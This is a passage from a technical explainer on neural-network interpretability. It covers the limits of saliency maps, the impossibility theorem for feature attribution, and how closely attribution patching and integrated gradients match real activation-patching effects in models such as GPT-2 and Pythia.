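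C and D are different functions, but they also have the same map. In C, the comma matters only because it passes on the sentiment of "dull", while in D every comma counts against the film. A reader who sees a coloured comma can't tell which is the case. As with "not good", the joint effects of words have to be included in one score per word. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain their own predictions, proves the stronger claim that one score per feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can work.

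A saliency map also leaves out the role of word order, as the planted pairs of tokens showed. It gives each word one number for the whole computation, so it can't show a word's sentiment changing between layers. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", GPT-2's vector for "doubt" starts on the negative side of the sentiment direction and later moves to the positive side. Tigges and colleagues checked 27 negated words and found that between 78% and 100% of them switched sides by the tenth layer, depending on how the researchers had found the direction.

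### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Besides the limits on what a map can display, there are limits on what anyone can infer from its scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024), addresses these for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means, in effect, that when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

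A classifier that counts exclamation marks is enough to show the idea. Suppose the baseline has none and the review has two, and that two models give these logits:

| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In both models, the logit rises by 2 between the baseline and the review, so every complete method gives the exclamation marks a score of 2. But a third exclamation mark would raise the first model's logit and lower the second's. If an analyst who sees the score of 2 predicts a rise with probability $q$, the prediction is right with probability $q$ for the first model and $1 - q$ for the second. These add up to 1 for any $q$, so on average over the two models the analyst does no better than someone who has never seen the score.

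Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to models with many features. They assume that the class of possible models includes functions that bend in different ways near the input, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. They also assume that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, while the baseline lies further away. Under these assumptions, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output ignores the feature.

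The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone can't guarantee an answer better than a guess. Because it covers the worst case, it doesn't show that integrated gradients is misleading for most trained sentiment classifiers, whose outputs may curve in less problematic ways than the second model's.

The theorem doesn't cover some questions. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the score does show what a further change would do. The plain gradient, by definition, measures the effect of infinitely small changes. Gradient×input isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in the example it gives 2 for the first model and −2 for the second, which have the right signs. The score of 2 also correctly predicts the effect of deleting both exclamation marks. But replacing "dull" with "slow" is neither a tiny change nor a return to the baseline.

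For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing it directly by running the model many times. The exclamation mark example needs only two runs. The word edits that tested a hypothesis about film reviews are tests of the same kind.

### Gradients and differences inside the network

Researchers can also score a network's internal components instead of its words. The most direct method is activation patching, in which they run the model on one text, replace a component's activity with its activity on a contrasting text, and measure how much the output changes. This gives the true effect of the replacement but takes a separate run for each component, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 32,491 connections between components.

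Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

Here $a$ is the component's activity on the original text, $a'$ is its activity on the contrasting text, and $M$ is the output of interest, such as a logit difference. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient×input with the contrasting text as the baseline. It also fails where the gradient vanishes.

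This is the saturation problem again. If a comma's activity $c$ contributes $\min(1, c)$ to the output and patching lowers $c$ from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1, but attribution patching predicts no change. With the gradient from the contrasting text, it predicts a fall of 2. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points, from 0.4 to 2, gives a fall of 0.8, and more points bring the estimate closer to 1.

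*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that a single gradient taken halfway along the path comes closer to the effect of real patching than one taken at the starting point. In the product network for "not good", the midpoint gradient gives 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", the same scores as integrated gradients.

Hanna and colleagues introduced a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, averaging gradients over five blends of the two texts' embeddings. They used the scores to select circuits, small sets of connections that should be enough for a task, and replaced the activity of all other connections with activity from the contrasting text. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits from ordinary attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. On all six tasks, the new version's circuits did at least as well as the ordinary ones. But when GPT-2 had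 to choose between two names, both kinds of circuit recovered only about 60% of its performance, compared with over 80% for circuits from real patching.

The new version's scores correlated better with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but were not consistently closer in size. One reason may be that blending the texts changes all the components at once, while real patching changes only one.

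### Estimates against real interventions

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) applied integrated gradients to one component at a time, such as an attention head, while holding the rest of the input fixed. The models had to choose the right name, continue with a later year or complete a fact. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

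| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 | Years | 44.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.6 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7 | 63.9 |

Integrated gradients had the lower error in all nine comparisons, including these seven. Large errors remain, even though completeness guarantees that integrated gradients reaches the true effect with enough steps when only one component changes. On the Pythia name task, going from 10 steps to 35 did not lower the error, so something other than the number of steps must contribute, such as a mismatch between what the gradients and the interventions measure.

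Zhang and Wang trace most of attribution patching's error to the way the rest of the network responds to a changed component. They propose a correction that includes the curvature of the output, $H$, along the change $\delta = a' - a$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

On GPT-2's name task, this reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3.0%. On the Pythia name task, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Such errors can hide an important component. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

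*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass instead. Zhang and Wang found that its estimates were significantly worse than those from ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note, however, that it is meant to find faithful circuits, and a method can do that well without estimating each component's effect accurately. In Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe's *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits.

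The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The estimates closely tracked the real effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. In language models, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) finds that gradient×input, integrated gradients and other methods rank internal components differently, mainly because they disagree about the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

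Estimates can be good overall and still miss many of the most important components. *FlyHack* (2026) tests integrated gradients and attribution patching on a model of a visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. The researchers replaced 604 connections one at a time to measure their true effects. A connection from the true top 20 outscored one from outside it more than 91% of the time. But only 44% to 66% of the true top 20 appeared in a method's own top 20, though this is far above the 3% expected by chance.

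Real interventions on a few components can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. They measured the true effects on some prompts, calculated each component's average error and used it to correct the estimates for other prompts. For models completing facts, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that the correction makes up for the computation used in the measurements within a few thousand prompts.
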